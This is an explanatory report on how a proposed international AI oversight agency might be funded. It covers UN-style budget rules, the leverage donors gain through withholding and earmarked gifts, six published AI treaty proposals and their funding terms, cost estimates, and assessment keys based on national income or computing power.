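# Funding an international AI agency: budget rules, donor leverage and the risk of capture

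## How are international agencies paid for, and how does money become leverage?

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which states would jointly oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Depending on the proposal, it would inspect data centres and laboratories, license the largest training runs, set safety standards, or do its own research. The risks include inspectors searching one country's companies but not a rival's, staff leaking the commercial or military secrets they see, and a director claiming powers that the founding treaty never granted.

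An international AI agency needs an income, and whoever can interrupt that income has some power over the agency. Proposals for an agency often leave out funding. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) tries to fill that gap by comparing the budgets of 20 existing international organisations. The comparison suggests that a panel that reports on the state of the science might cost $5 million to $50 million a year, a body that enforces standards $50 million to $500 million, and a joint research programme $1 billion to $10 billion. These figures are analogies rather than costings, but the size of the budget affects how much leverage a donor has. If the largest payer withdraws from a $20 million panel, a few other governments can probably cover the shortfall, whereas few could do so for a $5 billion laboratory.

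### Where the money comes from

An assessed contribution is a membership payment that a state is legally required to make to an agency. Members first agree on the agency's total budget, and each then owes a percentage of it. The scale of assessments is the table that sets these percentages, together with the formula behind them, and the assessment key is the measure used to divide the budget. The United Nations uses national income as its key, with a discount for poorer members, a ceiling of 22 per cent and a floor of 0.001 per cent (Baumann and Haug, 2024, *Financing the United Nations*). The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, relies mainly on the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet.

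A voluntary contribution is money that a state, foundation or company chooses to give and may stop giving. The UN calls voluntary contributions without conditions core funding. An earmarked contribution may go only to the purpose, project or country that the donor names. Most voluntary money in the UN system, which includes funds and agencies such as UNICEF and the World Health Organization, is earmarked. According to Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, the system received $46.8 billion in voluntary contributions in 2024, or 68.4 per cent of its income, and $41.4 billion of that was earmarked.

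A levy is a compulsory charge on an activity or on revenue, such as a set amount per unit of computing power or per dollar of AI sales, with the proceeds assigned to the agency. Dues on a tonnage key also follow an industry, but the members fix the total, and a growing industry only shifts each member's share. Under a levy, the law fixes a rate r and the income is r × A, where A is the amount of activity, so the total rises and falls with the industry even if no one has voted for the change. Members may still vote on how the agency spends the money.

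A fee for service is what a user pays an agency for work it does for that user, such as an audit or the registration of a radio frequency. UNOPS, a UN agency that carries out projects for others, earns all its income this way. According to Curl's figures, the International Telecommunication Union drew 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget from filing fees, publication sales and similar charges. The UN Chief Executives Board (2024), which compiles the UN system's accounts, lists such income as "revenue from other activities", alongside assessed, core and earmarked money.

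### One budget year

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is an example of this sequence. Under the Financial Regulations of the United Nations (2013), the Secretary-General drafts the proposal and must send it to an advisory committee at least 12 weeks before the General Assembly's session opens. The advisory committee reports to the members. The Fifth Committee, a budget committee on which every member sits, then debates the proposal, and the Assembly adopts it. The regulations were written for two-year budgets, but the UN now budgets one year at a time.

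The first draft of the UN's regular budget for 2026 came to $3.715 billion, according to the United Nations record of the advisory committee's report. The Secretary-General then cut it under a reform programme called UN80. Members approved $3.45 billion, roughly $200 million more than the reduced proposal, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that they adopted it on 30 December without a vote.

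Bills go out within 30 days of that decision. Each member must pay in full within 30 days of receiving its bill or by 1 January, whichever is later. Any amount it still owes on the following 1 January counts as one year in arrears.

By 30 April 2026, 106 of the UN's 193 members had paid their assessed contributions in full, the best result for that date in 20 years. The UN had still received only $1.67 billion of the roughly $3.3 billion it had billed, according to *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (United Nations, 2026), the record of a briefing by the UN's top management official. She expected 91.1 per cent to be paid by December, which would leave a shortfall of nearly $300 million on top of older debts. The United States owed $2.04 billion, China $429 million and Japan $152 million. These April balances do not prove that governments are refusing to pay,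 because they include bills that a government may intend to pay in the autumn.

While dues are outstanding, a working capital fund covers the spending. Members pay advances into it in proportion to the scale of assessments, and incoming dues repay what it lends. Mir (2020), in *Financing the United Nations Secretariat*, put the UN's fund at $150 million, or about 19 days of spending when the year's bills came to $2.85 billion. In 2019 the Secretariat began drawing on the fund in July and had emptied it by August. A second reserve, the Special Account, lasted until late September. The Secretariat then borrowed from the leftover accounts of closed peacekeeping missions to make payroll, and by November it had exhausted those as well. By the autumn of 2025 the UN had again borrowed the entire working capital fund and expected to turn to the Special Account in October, according to the United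 Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*.

Once the reserves run out, the secretariat has to slow or stop work that members have already approved. Until 2026 an accounting rule made this worse. The UN had to credit unspent money against members' future dues, even when it had underspent only because members had not paid, so one year's shortfall reduced the next year's income. Members agreed in mid-2026 to stop crediting money that never came in (United Nations, *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*). But the debts remained, exceeding $6.5 billion across the regular budget, peacekeeping and the tribunals, according to UN News (2026). In October 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3.3 billion budget for 2027. Efficiency savings will not be enough to end the cash shortage, according to Global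 Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* describes a similar budget cycle at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with a board of governors in the middle. The IAEA is the nuclear inspectorate on which many proposals for an AI agency are modelled.

### How money turns into power

Members acting together can refuse an agency's whole budget or strike out a single line, such as the money for one inspection programme, and leave the rest of the agency running. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for budget decisions, but in practice members have worked by consensus since the 1980s. Baumann and Haug add that members use the budget process to micromanage the organisation, down to creating or abolishing mid-level posts. Because consensus requires everyone to agree, a single member can hold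 up the whole budget and use that power to bargain.

A member can also act alone after the vote by withholding, which means deliberately not paying its dues in order to obtain a change. The effect depends almost entirely on the member's share of the budget. In 2024 a member on the UN's minimum rate owed $31,509, too little to affect the UN's finances noticeably if it went unpaid. A member at the 22 per cent ceiling would leave a gap of about $700 million in 2026. The United States and China together account for 42 per cent of the regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). States that fall two years behind can lose their vote in the General Assembly, but that penalty does not itself replace the missing money.

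Withholding is also imprecise. A government may announce that it is refusing to pay for one programme it dislikes, but its bill is a share of the total, so the Secretariat records a general shortfall, as Mir explains. Everything that depends on the shared budget suffers. Nor can motive be inferred from a shortfall alone. Brazil's payments became erratic after 2013 because its budget deficit and its UN share both grew, while the United States has held back money for specific UN activities of which it disapproved. The two look alike in the accounts, so anyone who wants to count a debt as pressure has to find a demand attached to it.

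Earmarks let donors add money where they want it. The UN's rules encourage them, perhaps unintentionally. Under the 2013 regulations, a gift to the UN with no stated purpose goes into general revenue, which reduces the dues that all members owe. If the donor states a purpose, the money goes into a separate fund for it, so a donor that wants more of something done has good reason to name it. Baumann and Haug trace the growth of earmarking to the late 1980s, when rich countries no longer had a majority on UN governing bodies and wanted to fund priorities that would have been hard to get through an assembly where each country has one vote.

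A conditional gift gives the agency extra money and takes nothing from other members, but it gives the donor leverage once the agency has hired staff and planned its work around it. The donor can then exert the same pressure as a state that withholds its dues, simply by declining to renew, without breaking an obligation, running up arrears or risking a penalty. *Financing the United Nations* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that UN financing overall is drifting toward this kind of conditional, donor-driven money, and recommends that the next Secretary-General refuse conditions that prevent the organisation from carrying out agreed mandates.

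Levies and fees put financial pressure on an agency even when nobody threatens to withhold money, because its income depends on the activity it regulates. If half of an AI agency's budget came from a levy on computing power, and its inspectors found a danger serious enough to justify halting half of the world's large-scale computing, the halt would cost the agency a quarter of its budget. Fees raise the same worry on a smaller scale. Curl estimates that compulsory audits of about 45 leading AI companies, at some $200,000 each, would bring in roughly $10 million a year, which would cover between a fiftieth and a fifth of the cost of a body that enforces standards. Losing a fiftieth of its budget would hardly affect the agency, but if the share were a fifth, a director would think about the lost income before recommending that a company close.

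### Telling a check from capture

All of these powers can serve good or bad ends, so the form of the pressure does not show whether it is a check on the agency or capture. Financial leverage is a check if it responds to a breach of mandate, meaning that the agency has done something its treaty forbids or failed to do something the treaty requires. The evidence for a check is stronger if many members act and if they follow a procedure that existed before the dispute, because a payer with a private motive must then persuade others who do not share it. Leverage is capture if it moves the agency's findings, priorities or appointments toward a payer's interest instead of the agency's mandate. The reason a payer gives in public is poor evidence either way, because a government that wants a favour will usually describe it as reform.

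This test will miss some cases. One director may soften a report before any payer has complained, and another may keep the agency within the treaty because members could cut its budget if it strayed. Neither choice leaves much evidence, so the visible record understates both capture and restraint, and there is no obvious way to tell which it understates more.

In a hypothetical example of funding used as a check, inspectors from an AI agency copy the internal parameters of a company's model, which the treaty forbids. The agency's external auditor documents the copying. Under a rule in the agency's financial regulations, two-thirds of the members then vote to freeze the inspection division's travel money until the copies are destroyed and a new access log is working. Three months later the auditor confirms that both conditions have been met, and the freeze ends.

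In a hypothetical case of capture, an agency finds that a company's safety tests were falsified, and the company's home state pays 30 per cent of the agency's budget. Six weeks before publication, the state's dues fail to arrive, and its ambassador mentions over lunch that parliament is uneasy about the report. The published version describes the tests as incomplete instead of falsified. The dues arrive the following week, and no one alleges a breach.

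In a harder case, a state that pays a quarter of the budget withholds its dues and complains that the agency is singling it out, because 14 of the last 16 inspections took place on its territory. The count is correct, but the state also hosts 60 per cent of the world's largest computing clusters. If inspections were spread evenly across those clusters, about ten would have taken place there, and a schedule based on risk might well have included 14. After five months without the money, the agency moves some inspections to a rival country and appoints a national of the complaining state as deputy director.

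Whether there was a breach depends on the treaty's rules for choosing sites, and perhaps on risk assessments that the agency keeps secret. If the treaty requires inspections in proportion to computing capacity, the new schedule corrects a real fault. Even then, it is weak evidence that donor leverage works as a check on the agency, because one payer forced the change outside any procedure. If the treaty requires inspectors to go where the risk is greatest, the same change may be capture. The appointment is easier to judge, because a complaint about inspection sites does not justify a new deputy director.

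## What do published AI treaty drafts and agency blueprints say about money?

To tell whether donors are checking an agency or capturing it, an outsider needs to know what the agency may do, what each payer owes and who votes on the money. Published proposals for AI agencies cover the first at length and the other two briefly or not at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. The document is more than fifty pages long with its appendices, and its funding clause is one sentence.

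Reviewers of these proposals have paid little attention to money too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals made since 2023 by their risk thresholds, rules for developers, legal form and processes such as auditing and verification, but has no separate heading for finance. This is partly reasonable, since nobody can cost an agency before deciding what it does. But negotiators can revise a computing threshold every year, as several drafts require, while a rule on who pays is probably much harder to change once some members benefit from it.

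### Six proposals

Scher and colleagues would give the daily work to a Coalition Technical Body, which would track AI chips, check how their owners use them and monitor large training runs. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many of the same restrictions but puts them under an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state has a vote. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a shorter treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system.

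*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA and, separately, a venture in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would build the most advanced systems together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work at lower cost. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the consortium through which governments began running communications satellites in the 1960s. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that private donors pay for a temporary body while governments negotiate a permanent one.

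| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would approve the budget | Penalty in the funding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Executive Council members (at first the United States and China), through assessed contributions | The same Council, by consensus | None |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | All members, on a scale derived from the UN's, plus optional gifts | A conference of all members, one vote each | None |
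| Miotti and Wasil | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Belfield, inspection agency | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Forethought | Members, in money or in kind | Not specified, so presumably a simple majority of weighted votes | None |
| Harris and Deb | One or more philanthropists | Not specified | None |

Miotti and Wasil's treaty leaves the agency's budget to later talks because it obliges its members only to negotiate in good faith towards an agency. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two countries could be bound by the cap before anyone had discussed who would pay to verify it.

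### Who would control the budget

Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council pay the dues, set the scale of assessments and adopt the budget. They also appoint the head of the technical body, and each of them can veto its decisions. Every positive decision needs consensus, so either the United States or China could block the budget before any dues were billed. The funding article does not provide for continuing last year's budget in the meantime. Other states that join owe nothing towards the regular budget and have no vote on it.

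Control over money would add little to the power these two governments already held. If the technical body exceeded its mandate, one veto would stop it faster than withholding dues for months. The safeguards would fail if both governments wanted the same wrong thing, such as lenient treatment of their own companies. No other government would have a share of the budget to bargain with, and the text includes no separate standard, such as an outside auditor's finding, that a third country could use to show that the payers had captured the agency. Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because no agreement would work without both countries, and because a small number of decision-makers can change the rules quickly.

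A budget fight would do less damage under MIRI's proposed agreement than at most inspectorates. According to the *Summary* of the agreement, the United States and China would each run their own verification with their own intelligence services, so they could keep monitoring each other if the technical body ran out of money. Operators would also have to shut down any large computing facility whose chips the inspectors could not verify, and no training run above the monitoring threshold could begin without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A shortage of inspectors would therefore, on paper, idle the companies' chips, whereas in most industries it frees companies from oversight. This gives a government with a large AI industry a reason to keep paying, but it depends on governments enforcing the shutdowns when the agency cannot afford to check.

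The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has budget rules closer to the UN's. An Executive Council of 15 recommends the budget, and the conference of all members adopts it. The Council also sets the minimum and maximum dues for each member. Five of its seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten rotate among the other members. Because the Council decides by simple majority, the ten could raise the maximum even if all five objected. That protects the agency from its largest payers, but it could also push those payers towards earmarked gifts, as happened at the UN.

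The same draft provides for such gifts and lists what states may fund with them: research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, research on understanding what happens inside those systems, and helping members build their own expertise. The list does not include inspections. If negotiators treated it as complete, a donor could not pay for extra inspections of a rival, probably the most dangerous use of an earmarked gift. But the draft does not expressly forbid such payments, and it has no rule about gifts from companies.

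Forethought openly ties money to votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founding members 15 per cent between them, and each would invest in proportion to its share. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that refrain from training frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to later members and to companies, so that each sale could help pay for the next training run. Companies would share the profits but have no vote.

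Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold by itself. The full treaty text, published in Forethought's newsletter as *An international project to develop AGI*, requires two-thirds of the votes for decisions such as when to deploy a model and which company should build it, but not for the budget. Forethought estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that much, the United States would owe $520 billion and the other founders would owe a combined $150 billion.

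Selling shares to companies might also weaken the two-thirds rule. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent, at most 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of those votes, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. Forethought puts the American share of votes at 52 per cent, which suggests that the non-voting shares would still count in the total, but the treaty text does not settle the point. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the treaty text omits this safeguard.

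Forethought relies on physical controls to restrain the United States, which would hold 52 per cent of the shares and so have little to fear from the other investors' financial leverage. Half of the project's computing power would sit in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the engineering allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so that no government could run it alone. Forethought calls the note unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

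Belfield gives the inspection agency three tasks (setting safeguards, monitoring compliance and sharing the benefits of AI) and describes five phases of growth, but does not set a budget. The agency itself would cost very little in the early phases, because national AI safety institutes would run the tests and the host government of each AI summit would supply the secretariat. National governments would bear these costs, and each would decide how much testing to fund. A shared inspectorate would need its own money only in the later phases, when inspectors started visiting data centres. By then, governments might be used to paying for the work at home, where they control it.

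Belfield sees cost sharing as one of the main attractions for the United States of the joint venture with allies and companies, since a frontier computing cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield considers giving members votes based on their contributions, as the International Monetary Fund does, but thinks it more likely that the United States would make the decisions and merely notify or consult the others. The allies' protection would be their ability to leave with their money, chips and engineers, so the project would have to act in ways that most of them could accept.

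Of the six proposals, this proposal comes closest to treating financial dependence as a restraint. The restraint works only while the United States needs what the allies contribute. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips, so both could make a strong threat. A country that contributed only cash would have a weaker one, particularly after the cluster had been built.

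Harris and Deb ask for a gift in the tens of millions of dollars to support an institution of 50 to 60 experts for three years. It would help governments write compatible AI laws, develop technical standards and coordinate research, and its founders could then hand it to the UN. They acknowledge that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical and call for checks on the funders' power, but they do not say who would sit on the board or approve the spending. Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology policy, so the proposal comes partly from the donors' side.

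They suggest learning from the United Nations Foundation, which the media owner Ted Turner created with a $1 billion donation in 1997. UN officials oversee how the UN uses that money through a fund with an advisory board chaired by the Deputy Secretary-General. But the UN was already a large institution with its own rules and income, and the interim body would start with neither. Handing the interim body to the UN would not solve the income problem either, because the UN would receive the staff and assets just as the original gift ran out.

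### When a payment does not arrive

None of the six proposals attaches a penalty to its funding terms, but some contain provisions that members could adapt. Under the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council may respond to a violation by requiring extra monitoring, calling for sanctions or demanding that a state give up AI hardware. It is unclear whether a missed payment would count as a violation. Even if it did, the debtor would be one of the Council's two members and could block a response, because decisions need both members' consent. Suspending the debtor's vote, the usual UN remedy, would leave the Council with only one voting member.

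Forethought's treaty has a similar difficulty. Enforcing the project's agreements takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. Shares offer a remedy that dues lack. In an ordinary company, an investor who skips a funding round ends up with a smaller percentage of the shares and votes, without anyone having to accuse it of anything. Forethought fixes the founders' percentages but does not say whether a missed payment would change them. A rule reducing them would be simple to add, and a founder that stopped paying would then gradually lose control.

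Belfield would bar countries that fail to meet the inspection agency's safeguards from importing the most advanced AI chips. Members could also require countries to be up to date on their dues, though Belfield does not suggest it. The threat would work on countries that buy chips from abroad, but much less on the United States and the allies that control the supply, which are also likely to be among the largest contributors.

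The timing of payments matters most to a philanthropic donor's leverage. A donor that paid for all three years on the first day would have little leverage over the institution until the money ran low, while paying in annual instalments would give it a new chance to object each year. Harris and Deb ask for a gift that covers three years but do not specify how the donor should pay it. Doing so would strengthen their call for checks on funders.

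### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out a detailed funding plan for expanding access to AI, not regulating it. The General Assembly requested the plan in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology, and the Secretary-General presented it in July 2025. It proposes a Global Fund for AI to help the least equipped countries acquire a minimum of skills, data, models and computing power. The fund would begin with $1 billion to $3 billion and close once it had met its goals.

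The fund would rely mainly on voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropies. Donors would sit on its steering committee alongside UN bodies and representatives of the recipients. Independent technical panels would assess the investments, and the fund would publish contributions and decisions. Donors could still use their seats to favour certain countries or to steer purchases towards their own technology companies. Because the fund would have no inspectors, donors could not use their money to obtain lenient inspections. The plan is therefore a weak precedent for an oversight agency, where the same seats would give donors influence over findings about themselves.

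The Secretary-General also suggested that a group of large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. The idea draws on a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health programme. The AI version would be a donation rather than a tax, so a company that disliked the fund's decisions could leave the group.

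Bonds would bind donors more firmly. Governments that support Gavi, the vaccine alliance, have signed legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges and passes the proceeds to Gavi immediately, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The Secretary-General proposed bonds as a way to raise money early, but they also reduce donors' leverage. A government is free not to sign, but once it has signed, it cannot punish the recipient by stopping payment without breaking a legal commitment to investors who are not involved in the dispute. An oversight agency could raise money the same way, though governments would have to commit for a decade or more before seeing how the agency behaved.

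These were options for the Assembly to consider, and the plan came with no pledges. The Secretary-General noted that several earlier funding promises for AI had not identified where the money would come from. According to Harris and Deb, private foundations had already funded the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that later recommended a global fund, so it did not have to wait for contributions from member states.

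France offered a similar mix before it hosted the 2025 AI summit. Belfield reports that the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards. Belfield mentions no budget or funding rate for the World AI Organization, which would have had to say no to companies and governments.

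### What an agency would cost

Curl estimated costs for six functions in all, including the three mentioned earlier.

| Function | Estimated annual cost | Curl's points of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | $5 million to $50 million | The UN's climate panel, at $10 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million | The UK's AI safety institute at about $132 million, the American one at $10 million |
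| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | The IAEA |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion | The World Health Organization |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | A planned US research computing programme, at $2.6 billion over six years |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion | Gavi and the Global Fund, which buy medical supplies |

The estimate for scientific assessment is probably the least out of date, since most of the money would go on people and meetings. Curl expected an AI panel to cost more than its climate counterpart because it would have to publish much more often and pay its experts. The climate panel relies on volunteers and reports every five to seven years. Harris and Deb's institution falls in the same range. A gift of $30 million, for example, would come to $10 million a year.

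The research estimate is the most outdated. Belfield, writing a month before Curl, put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, with the computing cluster costing about ten times as much as the run. Forethought's trillion-dollar figure is higher still. An agency with $10 billion a year could not keep up with companies spending that much. Curl already doubted that a public project could match them and preferred a more modest laboratory for researchers outside industry, or one that studied only the risks of AI. His range still makes sense for these laboratories, because a risk laboratory can test and adjust existing models without training its own from scratch.

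The cost of enforcement depends on how many places the agency has to watch. Curl had in mind about 40 companies able to build the most capable models. The MIRI agreement covers any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. The agency would also monitor chip factories and restrict some research. Moving the chips into a small number of supervised sites would make inspections cheaper, but someone would first have to find them all. A budget based on Curl's 40 companies could leave an agency enforcing the MIRI agreement short of money from its first year and dependent on whichever government offered to make up the difference.

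Curl argued that sharing the benefits of AI could be cheaper than sharing medicine, because subsidising access to a model costs less than buying vaccines. Internet connections and data centres would quickly raise the cost. The proposed Global Fund would spend between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year if it used its initial money over the two to four years the Secretary-General envisaged. Most of that range is below Curl's minimum, which fits the fund's narrower aim of helping the poorest countries get started.

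### Curl's five principles

Curl also drew five principles from the comparison. The most demanding is that an agency should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution. He argues that the agency cannot depend on the goodwill of the United States or China, because any decision that appears to favour one will anger the other. The International Organization for Migration, which received 95 per cent of its 2024 budget in voluntary contributions, would fail this test, and so would Harris and Deb's institution. The MIRI agreement would pass because it has no voluntary money. But the test does not account for dependence on one large member's dues. If the agreement's two founding members paid equal shares, either could remove half of the budget by withholding its payment.

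Curl proposes leniency for members that cannot pay their dues. In 2011, when Greece could not afford both its own research institutes and its dues to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, CERN temporarily suspended the dues and kept Greece as a member. For members that can pay but do not, Curl suggests cutting off benefits such as scientific reports, computing resources, model evaluations or emergency assistance. Refusing to evaluate a debtor's models or help it in an emergency would be a poor choice for a safety agency, because it would expose every other country to the danger the agency exists to prevent. Withholding computing time and seats at meetings would be safer.

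Two further principles are that an agency should have formal rules for earmarked gifts and that it should earn some of its own income, for example by charging for audits. The International Organization for Standardization received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the standards its members sell.

The remaining principle is that the assessment key should reflect what members gain from the agency. The World Trade Organization does this by charging members according to their share of trade. For a joint AI laboratory, Curl suggests counting each country's researchers or their publications. If CERN used such a key, Italy, which supplies 16.1 per cent of its personnel, would pay more than Germany, which supplies 9.3 per cent and has a larger economy. Members might manipulate the count, so Curl would cap each country's contribution and require the laboratory to hire on merit.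 He would also consider separating payment from voting power, as CERN does by giving every member one vote.

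## If members paid fixed shares, who would pay for an AI agency?

Fixed dues let every member know in advance what it owes, but the amounts depend on the assessment key, the formula that divides the budget among members. Negotiators would probably start from the UN's key, as the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft does, because 193 governments already accept it. The main alternative is to charge countries for the activity the agency regulates, which for an AI agency means computing power. This would produce very different bills from the UN's key.

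### How the UN calculates its scale

The UN General Assembly adopts a scale of assessments every three years on the principle that members should pay according to their means. *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (UN General Assembly, 2024) lists the percentages for 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts from gross national income, the total that a country's residents and companies earn in a year. UN statisticians average it over three years and over six to limit the effect of one unusual year on a country's bill. They convert it to dollars at market exchange rates unless those rates would badly distort the result.

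Poorer countries then receive two deductions, one for debt and one for low income per person. If T is the average income per person across all members and y is a poorer country's own figure, the low-income deduction removes this fraction of its national income from the calculation:

0.8 × (T − y) / T

A country with half the average income per person has 40 per cent of its income left out of the calculation, while a country at or above the average receives no deduction. Each member's percentage is its share of the total adjusted income.

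Whatever this arithmetic gives, no UN member pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent, and none of the least developed countries (the UN's list of the poorest) pays more than 0.01 per cent. The ceiling was 25 per cent until 2000, when members lowered it under pressure from the United States, which was behind on its dues. Because the percentages must add up to 100, any amount that a discount or ceiling takes off one country's bill is added to the bills of others.

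For an agency with a budget of $400 million a year, each member at the minimum rate would owe $4,000 and the United States would owe $88 million. That budget is within Curl's range for a body that enforces standards and close to the regular budget of the IAEA, which proposed to collect €439 million from its members for 2026.

National income is a convenient basis for setting shares because governments already measure it, but it has little to do with how much work a country would create for AI inspectors. The United Arab Emirates would owe $2.3 million on the UN scale. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, listed plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest in its database. If the developers finish it, inspectors might spend more time there than in most of the countries that would pay more.

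### Keys tied to the regulated activity

The existing models are the International Maritime Organization, which bases members' dues largely on their shipping tonnage, and the World Trade Organization, which bases them on members' share of trade. Curl supports such formulas because members should pay in line with what they gain. That argument should make the dues easier for governments to defend at home.

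The shipping key can charge countries other than those where the people who profit live. Many shipowners register their vessels in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, though most of these owners live elsewhere. The International Maritime Organization counts tonnage by country of registration, so these three countries rank among its largest payers, although together they owe only 0.088 per cent of the UN's regular budget.

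Curl's argument works less well for an inspectorate. A country with no data centres might gain as much as the United States from an inspection that prevents a disaster. A computing key would charge countries for the inspections they make necessary, much as a pollution charge makes polluters pay for the damage they cause. That may be fair, but it would not make the largest payer want a stronger agency. If the United States paid 72 per cent of the budget, every extra $1 million of inspections would cost it $720,000, compared with $220,000 on the UN scale. It would have a good reason to prefer a smaller budget, because it would be paying most of the cost of inspecting its own companies more often.

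### What each country would owe

The 72 per cent comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), the newest published estimate. Based on customs records, it estimates that the United States has received that share of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips that China makes itself. The table applies both keys to a $400 million budget and assumes that every UN member joins.

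| Member | Share on the UN scale | Dues on the UN scale | Share of AI computing power | Dues on a computing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $88 million | 72% | $288 million |
| China | 20% | $80 million | about 10% | about $40 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | $27.7 million | counted with other members | counted with other members |
| All other members | 51.1% | $204.3 million | about 18%, including Japan | about $72 million, including Japan |

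Under the computing key, the United States would pay more than three times as much and China would pay half as much. The other members together would save $160 million a year, so most governments would have a financial reason to vote for the change.

The two largest payers would each face a trade-off under a computing key. The United States would pay $200 million more and gain far more leverage over the agency. China would save $40 million but lose half of its leverage, while its main rival became the agency's largest source of income. Both sums are small compared with the cost of AI hardware. Epoch's 2025 database put the hardware for a single data centre that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning near Atlanta at $13 billion, about 45 times the yearly American dues under the key. Governments would probably argue about the key mainly because it affects their influence.

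### Disagreements about how to count

The General Assembly requires the experts who prepare its scale of assessments to use reliable, verifiable and comparable data. Figures on computing power do not yet meet that standard, and the choice of measure changes members' bills by tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Counting chips instead of their combined performance would raise China's dues, because it relies more on weaker chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch estimate, gives China 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their performance, which would make a difference of $32 million a year in dues. It also puts the American share of computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. A key that used only the latest deliveries would therefore add $24 million to the American bill, whereas a six-year average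 like the UN's would respond slowly to a fast-growing industry.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether to bill the country where a cluster stands, the country whose company owns it or the country whose developers use it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's users may be in another country, because customers can rent it remotely through the cloud. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent. The Abu Dhabi campus would count towards the Emirates' dues under a location key, but an ownership key could assign part of those dues to the United States, because American companies will help to operate the campus.

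Electricity might be easier to verify than chips, since a large data centre's power supply is hard to hide. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the United States' share at 67 per cent of the 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity it identified worldwide in 2024. That share would reach 73 per cent by 2030 under companies' announced plans. But if members' shares were based on power capacity, a country would pay the same for an old, inefficient chip as for a new one that does several times more work with the same electricity. The shares would also depend partly on what companies choose to announce.

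China could put forward very different numbers. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, that gives China 39 per cent of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31 per cent. Its categories probably differ from Epoch's. The Chinese government likes to advertise its lead in computing, but it might quickly revise its figures downward if they determined its dues.

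| Measure of computing capacity | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
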